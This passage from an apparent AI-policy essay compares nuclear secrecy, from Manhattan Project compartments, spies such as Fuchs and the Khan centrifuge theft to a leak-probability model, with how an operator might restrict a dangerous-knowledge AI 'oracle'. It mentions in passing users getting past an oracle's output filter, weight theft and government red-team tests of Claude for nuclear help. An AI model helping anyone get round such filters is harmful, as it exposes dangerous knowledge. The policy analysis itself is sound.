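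Most of the abolished Sigmas corresponded to technical subjects, such as manufacturing, testing or metallurgy. The three that remain correspond more closely to what an adversary could do, such as defeating a weapon's controls or building a crude device. An oracle's operator could reasonably take the department's current approach from the start and define its compartments by the misuse it fears, since a compartment for a whole subject such as chemistry would cover far too much.

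Vetting continues after the Department of Energy grants access. Holders complete a new questionnaire every five years, but the department is replacing this with continuous vetting, in which computers can check government and commercial records at any time. Staff may not penalise someone solely because of an unverified discrepancy. In 2024 the department updated its rules on how people can contest a refusal or revocation. When an employee no longer needs access, the employer has three working days to report it, and the security office then has three more to withdraw the clearance.

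### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

Compartmentalization is the practice of telling each worker only what their task requires. Quist shows that civilian scientists introduced it before General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the wartime bomb project and is famous for the practice. In 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, a government body led by eminent scientists, adopted the rule partly to convince the military that academics could keep secrets. The committee's secretary later judged that such rigid compartments had not been necessary, but that they had probably made the armed services more willing to share their secrets.

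Groves enforced the rule much more widely. People received only as much information as their jobs required. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers at the production sites could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without the general's permission. Quist adds that managers divided up the blueprints for the plants, ordered raw materials from several suppliers to hide their purpose, and sometimes had equipment made in one place and assembled in another.

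Groves used compartments to keep his scientists focused as well as to keep secrets from the enemy. He told the 1954 hearing on Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance that if he had shown his leading scientists the whole project, "they would just be frittering from one thing to another". His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, recalled saying that a high degree of secrecy was essential to stop outsiders from interfering in such a project. Since these motives had little to do with spies, some of the restrictions may have been tighter than security required.

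Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bomb, obtained an exception. He had to recruit people who could leave if they disliked the conditions, and Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that research could thrive in a military environment. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Groves and James Conant, a senior scientific administrator, therefore signed a letter promising that the laboratory would remain civilian through 1943. Oppenheimer also insisted that scientists had to talk across specialities to solve new problems, and he set up a weekly colloquium for them.

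Groves complained that the colloquium covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. According to a history published by OSTI, the Department of Energy's office for scientific and technical information, they compromised by admitting scientists to the colloquium and excluding technicians. Groves still banned discussion of engineering details at the Chicago and Oak Ridge sites and of production schedules, although Los Alamos badly needed to know both. The laboratory became one large compartment, where scientists talked fairly freely inside a guarded fence.

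### Delay and danger

Leo Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalization had kept American scientists from realising in 1940 that they could produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb. British scientists, who were free to compare notes, worked this out and told the Americans in mid-1941. Without that delay, Szilard claimed, the United States would most likely have had atomic bombs before the invasion of Europe.

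Szilard's claim rests on a guess about how quickly an enormous industrial effort could have started. He also had a strong interest in making it, since he opposed the Army's control of atomic research. But he dated the compartments to November 1940, well before the Army took over, and said that the scientists themselves had kept to them without seeing the damage, so his charge is not simply a complaint about Groves.

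A dispute over one method of enriching uranium provides firmer evidence. Groves knew by December 1942 that the Navy was running a pilot plant for it, but the project did not adopt the method until 1944. Szilard said it did so only because at least two scientists broke the rules by passing the information between compartments, and officials then requested it formally. An Army representative told senators that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week. If that is right, the time lost was small compared with the length of the project, though an extra week of war meant more deaths.

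Groves tried to get warnings past the compartments. He testified that anyone who thought something was delaying the project by even a day had a duty to telephone him directly, but he qualified this with "insofar as he understood it". A worker who knew only one component could hardly tell that another site had already solved the problem.

Compartments may also have endangered workers. The chemist Harold Urey told the Senate that staff at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge learned of the risk of an accidental chain reaction only because a scientist from Los Alamos happened to visit. Quist doubts that the danger was real. He cites a private account from 1988 that the staff already knew of the risk and had designed their equipment to avoid it. The visitor recommended a wider safety margin, but later measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe. Richard Feynman, a physicist at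 Los Alamos, gave a more alarming version in his memoirs. Even if the 1988 account is right, the two sites relied on a chance visit to compare their safety calculations.

An oracle would avoid much of this harm if it reasoned over all the information and only its answers were restricted. It could notice that a chemist's problem resembled one that an engineer had solved, and tell the chemist the solution without revealing where it came from. It could also warn a worker of a danger without explaining the secret physics behind it.

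### Outsiders, careless insiders and Klaus Fuchs

Fences, guards and secure networks protect secrets from outsiders. They do little against a careless employee, who already has access, and even less against a disloyal one. The nuclear system uses other measures for these two threats.

Most of the wartime leaks that investigators uncovered came from carelessness or ignorance, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's official history, *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Need-to-know reduces the damage because people cannot let slip what they were never told. Training and the threat of punishment also help. People who sign the Department of Energy's *Security Acknowledgement* (2025) accept that they may lose their access if they are grossly careless with secrets. Such rules do not always work. Congressional auditors wrote *DOE Needs to Improve Control Over Classified Information*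 after two hard drives containing highly sensitive weapons information disappeared from Los Alamos.

An oracle could apply need-to-know more precisely than a document system can, because it can write each answer for one person's task. A classified report is written for many readers and usually contains more than any one of them needs. If a hospital asks an oracle whether a sample is safe to handle, the oracle can give handling instructions without explaining what makes the sample dangerous. A careless reader would then have much less to leak.

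Vetting and compartments are meant to guard against disloyalty, but vetting can fail, as it did with Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. British officials cleared him for secret atomic work despite reports of his politics, and Groves's organisation accepted their assurance when he came to the United States with a British team in late 1943. He worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and gave Soviet intelligence detailed information about the bomb. He confessed in 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

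Security officers worried about Oppenheimer, who had given money to communist causes and had communist friends and relatives. In June 1943 Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, concluded that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Groves ordered his clearance the next month "irrespective of the information which you have", because he considered Oppenheimer essential. Nobody has since produced convincing evidence that Oppenheimer was a spy. Officials also had information about Fuchs's communist connections. They cleared both men because they needed physicists, and could not tell from the security files that only Fuchs was passing on secrets. An oracle's operator would have similar trouble with a brilliant user or employee, because managers would have a reason to discount warnings about someone so valuable to the company.

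Compartments are supposed to limit the damage when vetting fails. But the compromise over the Los Alamos colloquium admitted scientists, including Fuchs, and excluded technicians. David Greenglass, an Army machinist there who also spied for the Soviet Union, had much less to offer. Excluding technicians therefore probably limited what Greenglass could pass on, but not what Fuchs could. The compromise gave the widest access to the people whose understanding made them most useful to the project, who would also be the most useful to a foreign government.

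### One system that knows every compartment

Compartments protect a secret because each person holds only a part of it and the parts are hard to bring together. Groves wrote in his memoir, as quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), that intelligence services learn much of what they know by assembling scattered published facts. An oracle that has learned from many fields has already brought such facts together.

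Dividing the oracle's users by subject would not keep the subjects apart. Suppose an operator lets chemists ask only about chemistry and engineers only about machinery. A good answer to a chemist's question draws on whatever is relevant, so it may depend on restricted engineering knowledge that the chemist didn't ask for. The operator therefore has to check each answer before delivering it, considering both what it reveals and what the same user has already learned.

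In a simple version of this arrangement, the Los Alamos library kept a list of the people who had received access to all or parts of secret documents. An oracle's logs would serve the same purpose in far more detail, but the operator could still miss two customers who shared their answers, or one customer with several accounts. Groves could make it difficult for people from different sites to meet, which a company can't do with its customers.

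An operator could instead train separate models on separate bodies of knowledge. A model that had never seen the dangerous material could not repeat it, however cleverly someone questioned it, and a thief who stole the model would get only one part of the knowledge. This is the closest equivalent to the wartime compartments, and it would bring back the problem that Szilard described, since no model could combine ideas from different fields. The separation would also become less reliable as models improved. Like Phillips, the Princeton student, a model that reasoned well enough might work out much of what its developers had left out. Removing enough physics from its training to prevent this would ruin the model for most scientific work.

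Using one model with different limits for different users preserves its ability to combine ideas. The operator can also change a user's permissions within minutes, whereas retraining a model takes much longer. The drawback is that security depends entirely on the limits. In the Manhattan Project, a spy in one uranium plant could give away only what people there knew, but a user who gets around a single oracle's output filter may gain access to all its knowledge. Theft of the model's weights would be worse, because the thief could keep asking it questions that nobody had thought of when it was stolen.

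The model could also run inside a classified facility. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported in 2024 that Anthropic had been working since April with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Government specialists tested whether people could use Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to help develop weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in a top secret environment. It did not disclose the findings because the subject was sensitive, but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

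That arrangement gets around a private company's difficulty in finding someone who may lawfully judge a nuclear answer. But the specialists were testing a model that the public could also use, and their work did not give anyone a secret oracle. A facility that kept its oracle entirely inside would protect the answers well but serve very few people, and it would still need limits for each user. The department's 2026 order on weapons data requires networks to restrict each person to the information they need, and it bans Sigma data from SIPRNet, a government network for secret information. An oracle that had learned Sigma data and answered anyone with a Q clearance would defeat the purpose of the Sigmas.

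A sensible operator might combine these methods, using one model with individual limits for most subjects and a separate system in a guarded facility for the few subjects where a single failure would be intolerable. The filter for ordinary users would then have less to protect.

### Vetting the staff and the users

Some of the operator's own staff would see unfiltered answers, including the people who test the model, those who read its logs to improve the filter, and the engineers who can copy the weights. Any of them could pass secrets to another country, as Klaus Fuchs did when he gave the Soviet Union information about the atomic bomb.

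The existing clearance system would not cover most of the AI company employees who read an oracle's answers. The Department of Energy's order forbids offices to use clearances merely to check whether a contractor's employee is fit for the job. An answer about a software flaw is also not normally classified, so reading it would not justify a clearance. AI companies hire researchers from all over the world, but foreign citizens can receive limited access only in rare cases, when they have unusual skills and no qualified American is available. Congress could create a new kind of clearance for these jobs, but until it did, companies would have to investigate their employees without the government's records.

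The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* might be a better model for the engineers. It continuously evaluates the physical and mental suitability of people who have unescorted access to certain nuclear materials, facilities and programmes. Weights resemble nuclear material in that whoever takes them gains a lasting capability, not just a single fact. Protecting them is still an unsolved problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how developers could secure their weights and algorithmic secrets among its open research questions.

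The operator could at least divide the logs by subject, with one reviewer reading answers about software and another reading answers about disease, so that no reviewer saw everything the model produced. These compartments would work much as Groves's did, because the reviewers, unlike the model, start out with only part of the knowledge. Compartments do not work for the engineers who handle the weights, since any complete copy contains the knowledge in every compartment.

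Vetting the users is a larger task, though the United States already vets people in large numbers. ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022) puts the number of people eligible for classified access in 2019 at 4.2 million, of whom 1.3 million had Top Secret clearances. Far fewer people are cleared for nuclear secrets. Wellerstein obtained figures showing that 92,177 people had a Q clearance in April 2021, down from 98,103 a year earlier.

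Those numbers show that a government can vet millions of people, but its methods suit employees better than customers. An investigation for a Q clearance cost about $5,600 in 2019, so vetting a million users to that standard would cost about $5.6 billion. Investigators also depend on records. Staff must approve an applicant when they have no information of concern, which is fair to an American with decades of searchable history. Under the same rule, they would also have to approve a customer from a country whose files nobody could search. Some AI companies have begun to verify the identities of certain users, but this doesn't establish whether those users can be trusted.

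Even accurate vetting gives less protection as the vetted group grows. Suppose one in every 50,000 people it clears is dangerous. A group the size of the Q holders would then include about two dangerous people, while a service with 100 million vetted users would have about 2,000. The operator could reduce that number only by barring most users, including honest ones, from the dangerous subjects.

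Need-to-know has a related weakness. At a nuclear laboratory, a supervisor who assigned the work can say whether an employee needs a document. An oracle's customers would describe their own need for restricted information, and a dangerous customer would make a convincing case. A subscription also gives access in advance for any purpose the customer later thinks of, which is close to the "unspecified classified work" that the Energy Department refuses to clear people for. The operator could ask hospitals, laboratories and software companies to vouch for named employees and particular projects, and withdraw access when each project ended. It would then have to check thousands of sponsors instead of millions of individuals. But a sponsor that wants its employees to have the best answers has an incentive to say that they need them.

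## How long nuclear secrets lasted

Clearances and compartments can keep a secret within a chosen group, but a rival may still learn it from a spy or work it out independently. Copying nuclear secrecy makes sense only if the secret lasts long enough to matter. How long nuclear secrets lasted depended on the secret and on who wanted it. The Soviet government had a detailed description of an American atomic bomb before the United States tested one, while the public had no substantial account of the hydrogen bomb until 1979.

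### Dates for four secrets

A fission bomb, the kind that destroyed Hiroshima, gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb also fuses light atoms and can be far more powerful. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas.

| Secret | First success | Next states | First substantial public disclosure | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors can make plutonium for a bomb | United States, 1941 (plutonium first isolated) | Soviet Union learned of it in March 1943 | Smyth Report, August 1945 | Espionage, then official release |
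| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949; Britain, October 1952; France, February 1960; China, October 1964 | Smyth Report, August 1945, without the key details of weapon design | Espionage, wartime cooperation with Britain, independent work |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 (in part) and November 1955; Britain, November 1957; China, June 1967; France, August 1968 | *The Progressive*, November 1979 | Mainly independent rediscovery |
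| Modern gas centrifuge | Soviet Union, 1950s; the United States reproduced it by 1960 | Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands by the early 1970s; Pakistan, about 1978 | Partly open until 1960, when the United States and its allies began to classify it | A returning engineer, then theft from a contractor |

The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb about four years after the United States, Britain seven years after, France more than 14 and China 19. The first Soviet test to use fusion came only nine months after the American one. However, as Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, most of the Soviet device's power came from fission, and the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb dates from 1955.

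These intervals depend on more than secrecy. China went from its first fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb in 32 months, while France took eight and a half years, probably because the two governments gave the work different priority. A test also comes long after a secret has got out. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in October 1944, nine months before the first atomic test. The secret had therefore reached Moscow before the four-year American monopoly on the bomb began.

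### Espionage and the Soviet bomb

In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic programme, noted that the latest documents he had reviewed from Soviet intelligence came to about 3,000 pages. The total was 10,000 pages, according to another Soviet account. Some of this material arrived quickly. In July 1941 a British government committee completed the MAUD report, which judged a uranium bomb feasible. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary that September. Meanwhile, the head of the American uranium committee had filed away his own copy without showing it to his scientists. According to Ord, the Soviets therefore had the British results at about the same time as the American scientists, and perhaps slightly earlier.

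Most of the spies acted from conviction. Soviet recruiters rarely offered the physicists money, because appeals to the good of the world worked better. The Soviet Union was an ally at the time, and the United States was openly sending it industrial information and, on request, a little deliberately impure uranium. Some of the spies may have seen passing on secrets as an extension of that aid.

Historians disagree somewhat about how much time the spies saved. Richard Rhodes, who wrote two standard histories of the bomb, estimates two years, mainly because the Soviets learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 and would otherwise have read about it in August 1945. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies a saving of two or three years. In 1951 a committee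 of the US Congress put the saving at 18 months or more. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study for readers interested in AI policy, concludes that spying probably sped up the programme, but that the Soviets could have built a bomb without it within a few years.

These estimates differ because each compares the real programme with a hypothetical one. Rhodes's figure depends on how much earlier the Soviets received an idea, but an early idea saves time only if people can act on it. In 1943 the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, and was short of uranium. Kurchatov thought that the uranium the Soviets took from defeated Germany had brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. If the uranium supply limited the programme's speed, some of the early information would have made no difference. The Soviets also could not fully trust the intelligence,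 so their scientists had to check it.

The bomb the Soviets tested in 1949 closely copied the American design, and in 1951 they tested a better one of their own. This supports the view that they could have built a bomb on their own by about 1951, but the evidence is imperfect because the designers of the second bomb had already learned from the first.

### Official release and what censorship gives away

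The United States government published much of the general science of the bomb. Groves expected many scientists to leave the project after the war and doubted he could keep them from talking, so he commissioned a public account from the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered uranium enrichment, reactors and plutonium production, and omitted the most sensitive parts of weapon design. Scientists could discuss whatever it contained, but they risked prosecution if they revealed what it left out.

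Ord thinks the Smyth Report would have greatly helped many other national programmes. It was less useful to the Soviets, who already knew much of it and used it mainly to confirm what their spies had told them. But officials had accidentally left a sentence about a problem in running reactors in the first edition, and they removed it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence, noticed the removal and realised that the problem was important.

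An oracle's operator could make the same mistake. When the operator tightens an output filter, anyone who kept the old answers can compare them with the new ones and see which subjects have disappeared. A gradual, slightly random change would reveal less but leave the dangerous answers available for longer.

In 1940 American physicists began to withhold papers on fission from journals. Quist reports that a Soviet expert noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus had appeared in American journals in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the United States had made the field secret. Ord doubts there was any realistic way to prevent the lack of papers from revealing the secrecy.

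Withholding the papers also had benefits. One of the papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Quist suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. But Ord points out that Soviet scientists had openly published work on the same properties of graphite and heavy water, and countries that could have used it seem not to have noticed. The Soviets in turn overlooked a 1940 American article on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, until their spies drew attention to plutonium three years later. A published fact can therefore go unnoticed for years, and a hint about where to look may help a rival more than the fact itself.

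The most valuable hint was that a bomb was possible at all. Ord compares a government considering a bomb project to a bidder in an auction where everyone pays and only the winner gets the prize. The government might spend a fortune and find that a bomb couldn't be built, or that it hadn't spent enough. Hiroshima showed that a bomb could be built, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. A company running an oracle would give away a similar hint if it announced that its system had solved some dangerous problem, even if it never released the solution.

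### Rediscovery

Some discoveries are obscure for years and then become obvious to many people at once. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet because of its military uses. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934 and made little of it. Nobody else is known to have reached it in the next four years. News of fission, which the idea had lacked, spread in January 1939, and Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published in March and April, ending the secret. Once fission was public, no agreement among a few physicists could have kept the secret for long.

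The hydrogen bomb also seems to have been within reach of any strong research group. DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981), physicists with no access to secret information about such weapons, report in *Born Secret* that they reviewed the draft of the *Progressive* article before the government tried to stop it. A couple of its ideas were new to them, but they agreed that any competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably arrive at them, and that a well-qualified team certainly would. They supported the magazine in the case, so they had a reason to play down the danger, but their opinion fits the dates, since four more countries tested hydrogen bombs before the magazine could print the article.

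The Nth Country Experiment directly tested whether physicists could rediscover how to design a nuclear bomb. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran it to learn how easily another country, the unknown "nth" one, could do so. The laboratory gave the task to young physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in May 1964, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. Their goal was to design a nuclear explosive powerful enough to matter militarily.

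The physicists in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment had some help with computing but could use only unclassified information. They could not carry out experiments, so they described the tests they wanted, and experienced staff told them the probable results. They finished in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory's experts judged the design credible, and Dobson, one of the physicists, later recalled hearing that it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

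Nobody built the device, and an able physicist is not a typical terrorist. The physicists got reliable answers from the laboratory's staff, whereas a real group could have lost months on a badly chosen experiment. The physicists also started from a public literature that the Smyth Report and later releases had enlarged. Still, the experiment shows that by the mid-1960s secrecy did not keep the outline of a workable design from two or three clever people. Other obstacles remained, chiefly obtaining the material.

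An oracle could easily repeat the experiment. It would know more physics than the three men did, and anyone could give it the same public sources. The operator of a rival oracle could therefore get the design without stealing it, and compartmentalizing access to the first oracle would not prevent this.

### Theft from a contractor

The modern gas centrifuge was never purely an American secret. American engineers tried centrifuges during World War II and gave up on them. A team in the Soviet Union that included captured German and Austrian specialists then built a much better machine, and one of its members, the Austrian Gernot Zippe, reproduced it at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s. Ord describes such centrifuges as about 50 times more efficient than other enrichment methods and notes that small teams built them with existing engineering techniques. He thinks the wartime teams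 failed because they committed to a basic design too early. Secrecy therefore protected something a good team could find on its own if it looked in the right direction.

From 1972 to 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm under contract to Urenco, the uranium enrichment consortium set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. His work included translating technical documents, and he copied centrifuge designs and details of suppliers. He went back to Pakistan at the end of 1975. Pakistan enriched its first uranium with centrifuges in about 1978 and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and most of the world learned how far it had spread only in 2003 and 2004.

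Three governments had kept the technology secret, but its protection depended on the precautions at one subcontractor. An oracle's operator would face the same risk from the outside firms that test its system, store its logs or resell its answers. Unlike the wartime spies' thefts, Khan's single theft supplied several more states long after he had left his job.

### A simple model of leaks

A secret with more holders should leak sooner, and some simple arithmetic shows how much sooner. Suppose that each holder has the same small chance *p* of leaking in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that one person stays silent for a year is 1 − *p*. The chance that *N* people all stay silent for *t* years is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* × *t* times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

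1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *t*)

Risk in this model depends only on the number of person-years, so a hundred people over ten years pose the same risk as a thousand people over one year.

Estimating *p* is difficult. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, David Robert Grimes (2016) tried to do so from three exposed scandals, to show that very large conspiracies soon come to light. The first was PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study in Alabama, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The third involved unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI.

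Grimes estimated a leak rate for each case from the number of people involved and the years until exposure, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then. PRISM, with 30,000 people and six years, had the lowest rate, about four leaks per million people per year. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, had a rate 60 times as high.

Applying both rates to the Manhattan Project's peak workforce of about 125,000 and to three possible sizes of an oracle's cleared user group gives these results:

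| Holders of the secret | Chance of a leak in one year, low rate | Chance in ten years, low rate | Time until a leak is as likely as not, low rate | Chance in one year, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.4% | about 1,700 years | 2% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 34% | 17 years | 91% |
| 125,000 (Manhattan Project at its peak) | 40% | 99% | 16 months | almost certain |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | almost certain | two months | almost certain |

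Grimes's own formula gives somewhat lower figures for large groups because it treats the chance of a leak in a year as an average rate of leaks. That rate cannot exceed one per year, so the chance of a leak in the first year never rises above 63%, even with a million people. This limit is an artifact of the formula, and the simpler version above avoids it.

Allowing for changes in the size of the workforce, Ord calculates that the Manhattan Project used about 220,000 person-years of work, which at the low rate implies about 0.9 leaks and a 59% chance of at least one. But he names four people who spied inside the American project, Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass, Theodore Hall and George Koval, a radiation officer at Oak Ridge. That is more than four times the number the low rate implies, and it counts only spies who have been discovered. Most of the 125,000 workers also knew very little, so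 the rate among people with something worth stealing must have been much higher. However, the spies passed the secret to one government, whereas Grimes's scandals became public. The American public knew nothing of the bomb until the government announced it.

### Criticisms of the estimate

Critics have attacked both Grimes's data and his mathematics. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that Grimes had only three cases and that the headcounts were guesses. The 30,000 for PRISM is the agency's entire staff, but Robbins thinks hundreds or even tens of people may have been involved. If 300 people knew, the same calculation would give a leak rate a hundred times higher.

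In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) points to an error in the opposite direction. Grimes could use only conspiracies that had failed, and nobody can count the ones that are still secret. Including them would lower the rate by an unknown amount. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought his generous headcounts more than offset it.

Hagen also argues that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so it was hardly secret in the way a surveillance programme was. He cites the philosopher M Dentith, who observed that none of the three people who exposed the scandals had taken part in them. Hagen grants that all three worked inside the institutions involved, which partly justifies the method. But the number of people who could find out has little to do with the size of the institution.

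Robbins also found a calculus error. In Grimes's original graphs, the total chance of exposure eventually fell as the conspirators died, although a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. Grimes published a *Correction* in March 2016. The error affected only groups that change in size, so the calculations for a constant group are unaffected. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes used the corrected formula with the same leak rate, so the later work does not confirm that rate.

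The model does support one conclusion, that the operator should limit how many people hold each dangerous answer, because this follows from the structure of the formula and not from the rate. If only a hundred of a service's million cleared users ever receive an answer, the first row of the table applies, which is the numerical case for need-to-know. But a dishonest user who can ask the question doesn't have to wait for one of the hundred to leak the answer. The effective number of holders therefore lies somewhere between the number of people who have the answer and the number who could get it.

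People also do not leak independently or at a constant rate. Vetting should make each person who holds a secret less likely to leak it, while a foreign intelligence service that seeks out sympathisers makes leaks more likely. An oracle's customers might be more likely to leak than nuclear scientists, since they would have sworn no oath and might see nothing sensitive in an answer they had paid for.

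### When rivals have their own oracle

The leak model leaves out independent discovery, which is probably the larger risk for a secret that an oracle could find. Suppose 100 people hold an answer and a single rival has a 10% chance each year of producing the same answer with its own system. The rival's chance is about 240 times the chance of a leak at Grimes's low rate, and still four times at the high rate. Each extra rival adds to the total risk. Rivals may also make the discovery at about the same time, as happened with the chain reaction, because companies train their models on similar material and read the same research.

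Toby Ord considered a plan in which a company makes its AI more powerful and then, just before the system becomes generally intelligent, stops to solve the problems of safety and control. The plan needs a lead over rivals long enough for the safety work. Judging by the wartime projects, Ord expects the key ideas to leak between two months and two years after a breakthrough, even with security like that of Los Alamos. Rivals would then be so close behind that the leader would have almost no time to spare, so safety research has to go on alongside the work on capability.

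He considers the objection that only the Soviets spied so successfully, and that they had unusual advantages, including a large network of communist sympathisers. He thinks the objection has some merit, but that spying will probably remain very effective. He also suggests that a commitment to openness in technology might now persuade people to leak, as communism did then, and that a company in peacetime may find it harder to keep secrets than a wartime laboratory did. His range of two months to two years applies to ideas, and the nuclear powers needed years to turn ideas into bombs. A rival AI company that already has the chips and engineers might need much less time to put an idea to use.

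The Soviet Union took 49 months to match the first American bomb. The gap in AI appears to be about a twelfth as long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many tests of ability into a single index. It reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. An earlier edition of the comparison gave three months.

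The size of the gap varies by subject and by method. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the gap was about seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that also applied to the index, its four-month gap would become nearly eight months.

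These figures measure general capability, so a particular answer could stay secret for more or less time than they suggest. An index averages performance over many subjects, so two models with the same score may differ a good deal on a single question. A closed model might have found its answer by luck after thousands of attempts, and an open model with a similar average might never find it. Alternatively, older models may have been well able to give the answer, in which case it was already exposed before anyone asked for it.

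How long an answer stays secret depends heavily on whether anyone asks for it. The neptunium article went unnoticed for three years because its Soviet readers did not know what to look for, and an answer that no rival thinks to request could stay secret far longer than four months. A public announcement or a suspicious refusal could end that secrecy at once, because a rival would then know what to ask its own model and could ask it thousands of times at little cost.

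The measured lag also covers only the time between closed models and open ones, and people could get the answer in other ways. A competitor's closed model may be only weeks behind the leader's, so it could give the answer well before an open model does. A user who gets past the leader's output filter gets the answer immediately. The lag can be longer than a comparison of released models shows, because a company may keep its strongest system to itself, as OpenAI has done with the model that wrote the mathematical manuscripts.

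The delay may still be useful. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many secrets succeed even though they eventually come out, because they only had to last until their keepers had finished what they were doing. A flaw in a widely used program might need to stay secret only for the few weeks it takes to repair, so six or seven months would be ample. A recipe for a new pathogen would still be dangerous after seven months, and defenders would be much safer when the first open model could supply it only if they had developed, tested and distributed a vaccine by then.

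## Whether secrecy or scarce material held back the bomb

A delay of months or years matters only if the people kept waiting could have used the answer. Many specialists think that most would-be nuclear powers lacked plutonium or enriched uranium, and that better instructions would not have helped them much. If they are right, an oracle's operator who copied nuclear secrecy would be copying the less effective part of the system for controlling nuclear weapons.

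### The case for material as the bottleneck

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice this means plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that weapons need, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Weapon Materials Basics*, and separating it is difficult and expensive because the isotopes are so alike. The Carnegie Endowment (2001), a foreign policy institute, wrote that most states could design an early type of atomic bomb on paper, and called the fissile material "the major technical barrier".

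Wartime spending fits the view that scarce material held back the bomb. According to Donald MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the workforce that built the Hanford reactors peaked at 45,000, while the technical staff at Los Alamos reached about 3,000. The laboratory's managers knew that their plutonium had cost about a billion dollars, so they had no reason to economise on the design work needed to avoid wasting it.

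Knowledge also spread much further than weapons did. By the late 1980s, enough about bomb design was public to fill an illustrated coffee-table book. In 1963, President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states would have nuclear weapons within a decade, as Minval recalls. Nine have them now, and nobody has publicly reported a terrorist group having one.

However, the small number of nuclear states reflects what governments wanted as well as what they could do. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes, Libya gave up its programme under American and British pressure, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies. South Africa built six warheads and then dismantled them. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) suggest that having only nine nuclear states and no terrorist bombs may be an indirect success of the secrecy laws, but they also write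 that atomic weapons "required infrastructure".

Terrorist groups provide slightly better evidence, because treaties and alliances do not bind them. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, told Canada's parliament that government studies in several countries had repeatedly found it plausible that a well-organised group could make a crude weapon (testimony on openparliament.ca). No group is known to have done so, which suggests that they have been unable to get the material. But Bunn also said that the work would need a range of technical skills and a sustained effort, so they may instead have lacked competent people.

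### What designers could not write down

MacKenzie thought that skill mattered more than the material view allows, and he made the case with Graham Spinardi in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully put into words, such as riding a bicycle. A spy can copy a document, but anyone who wants the tacit knowledge must learn it from someone who has it or work it out again.

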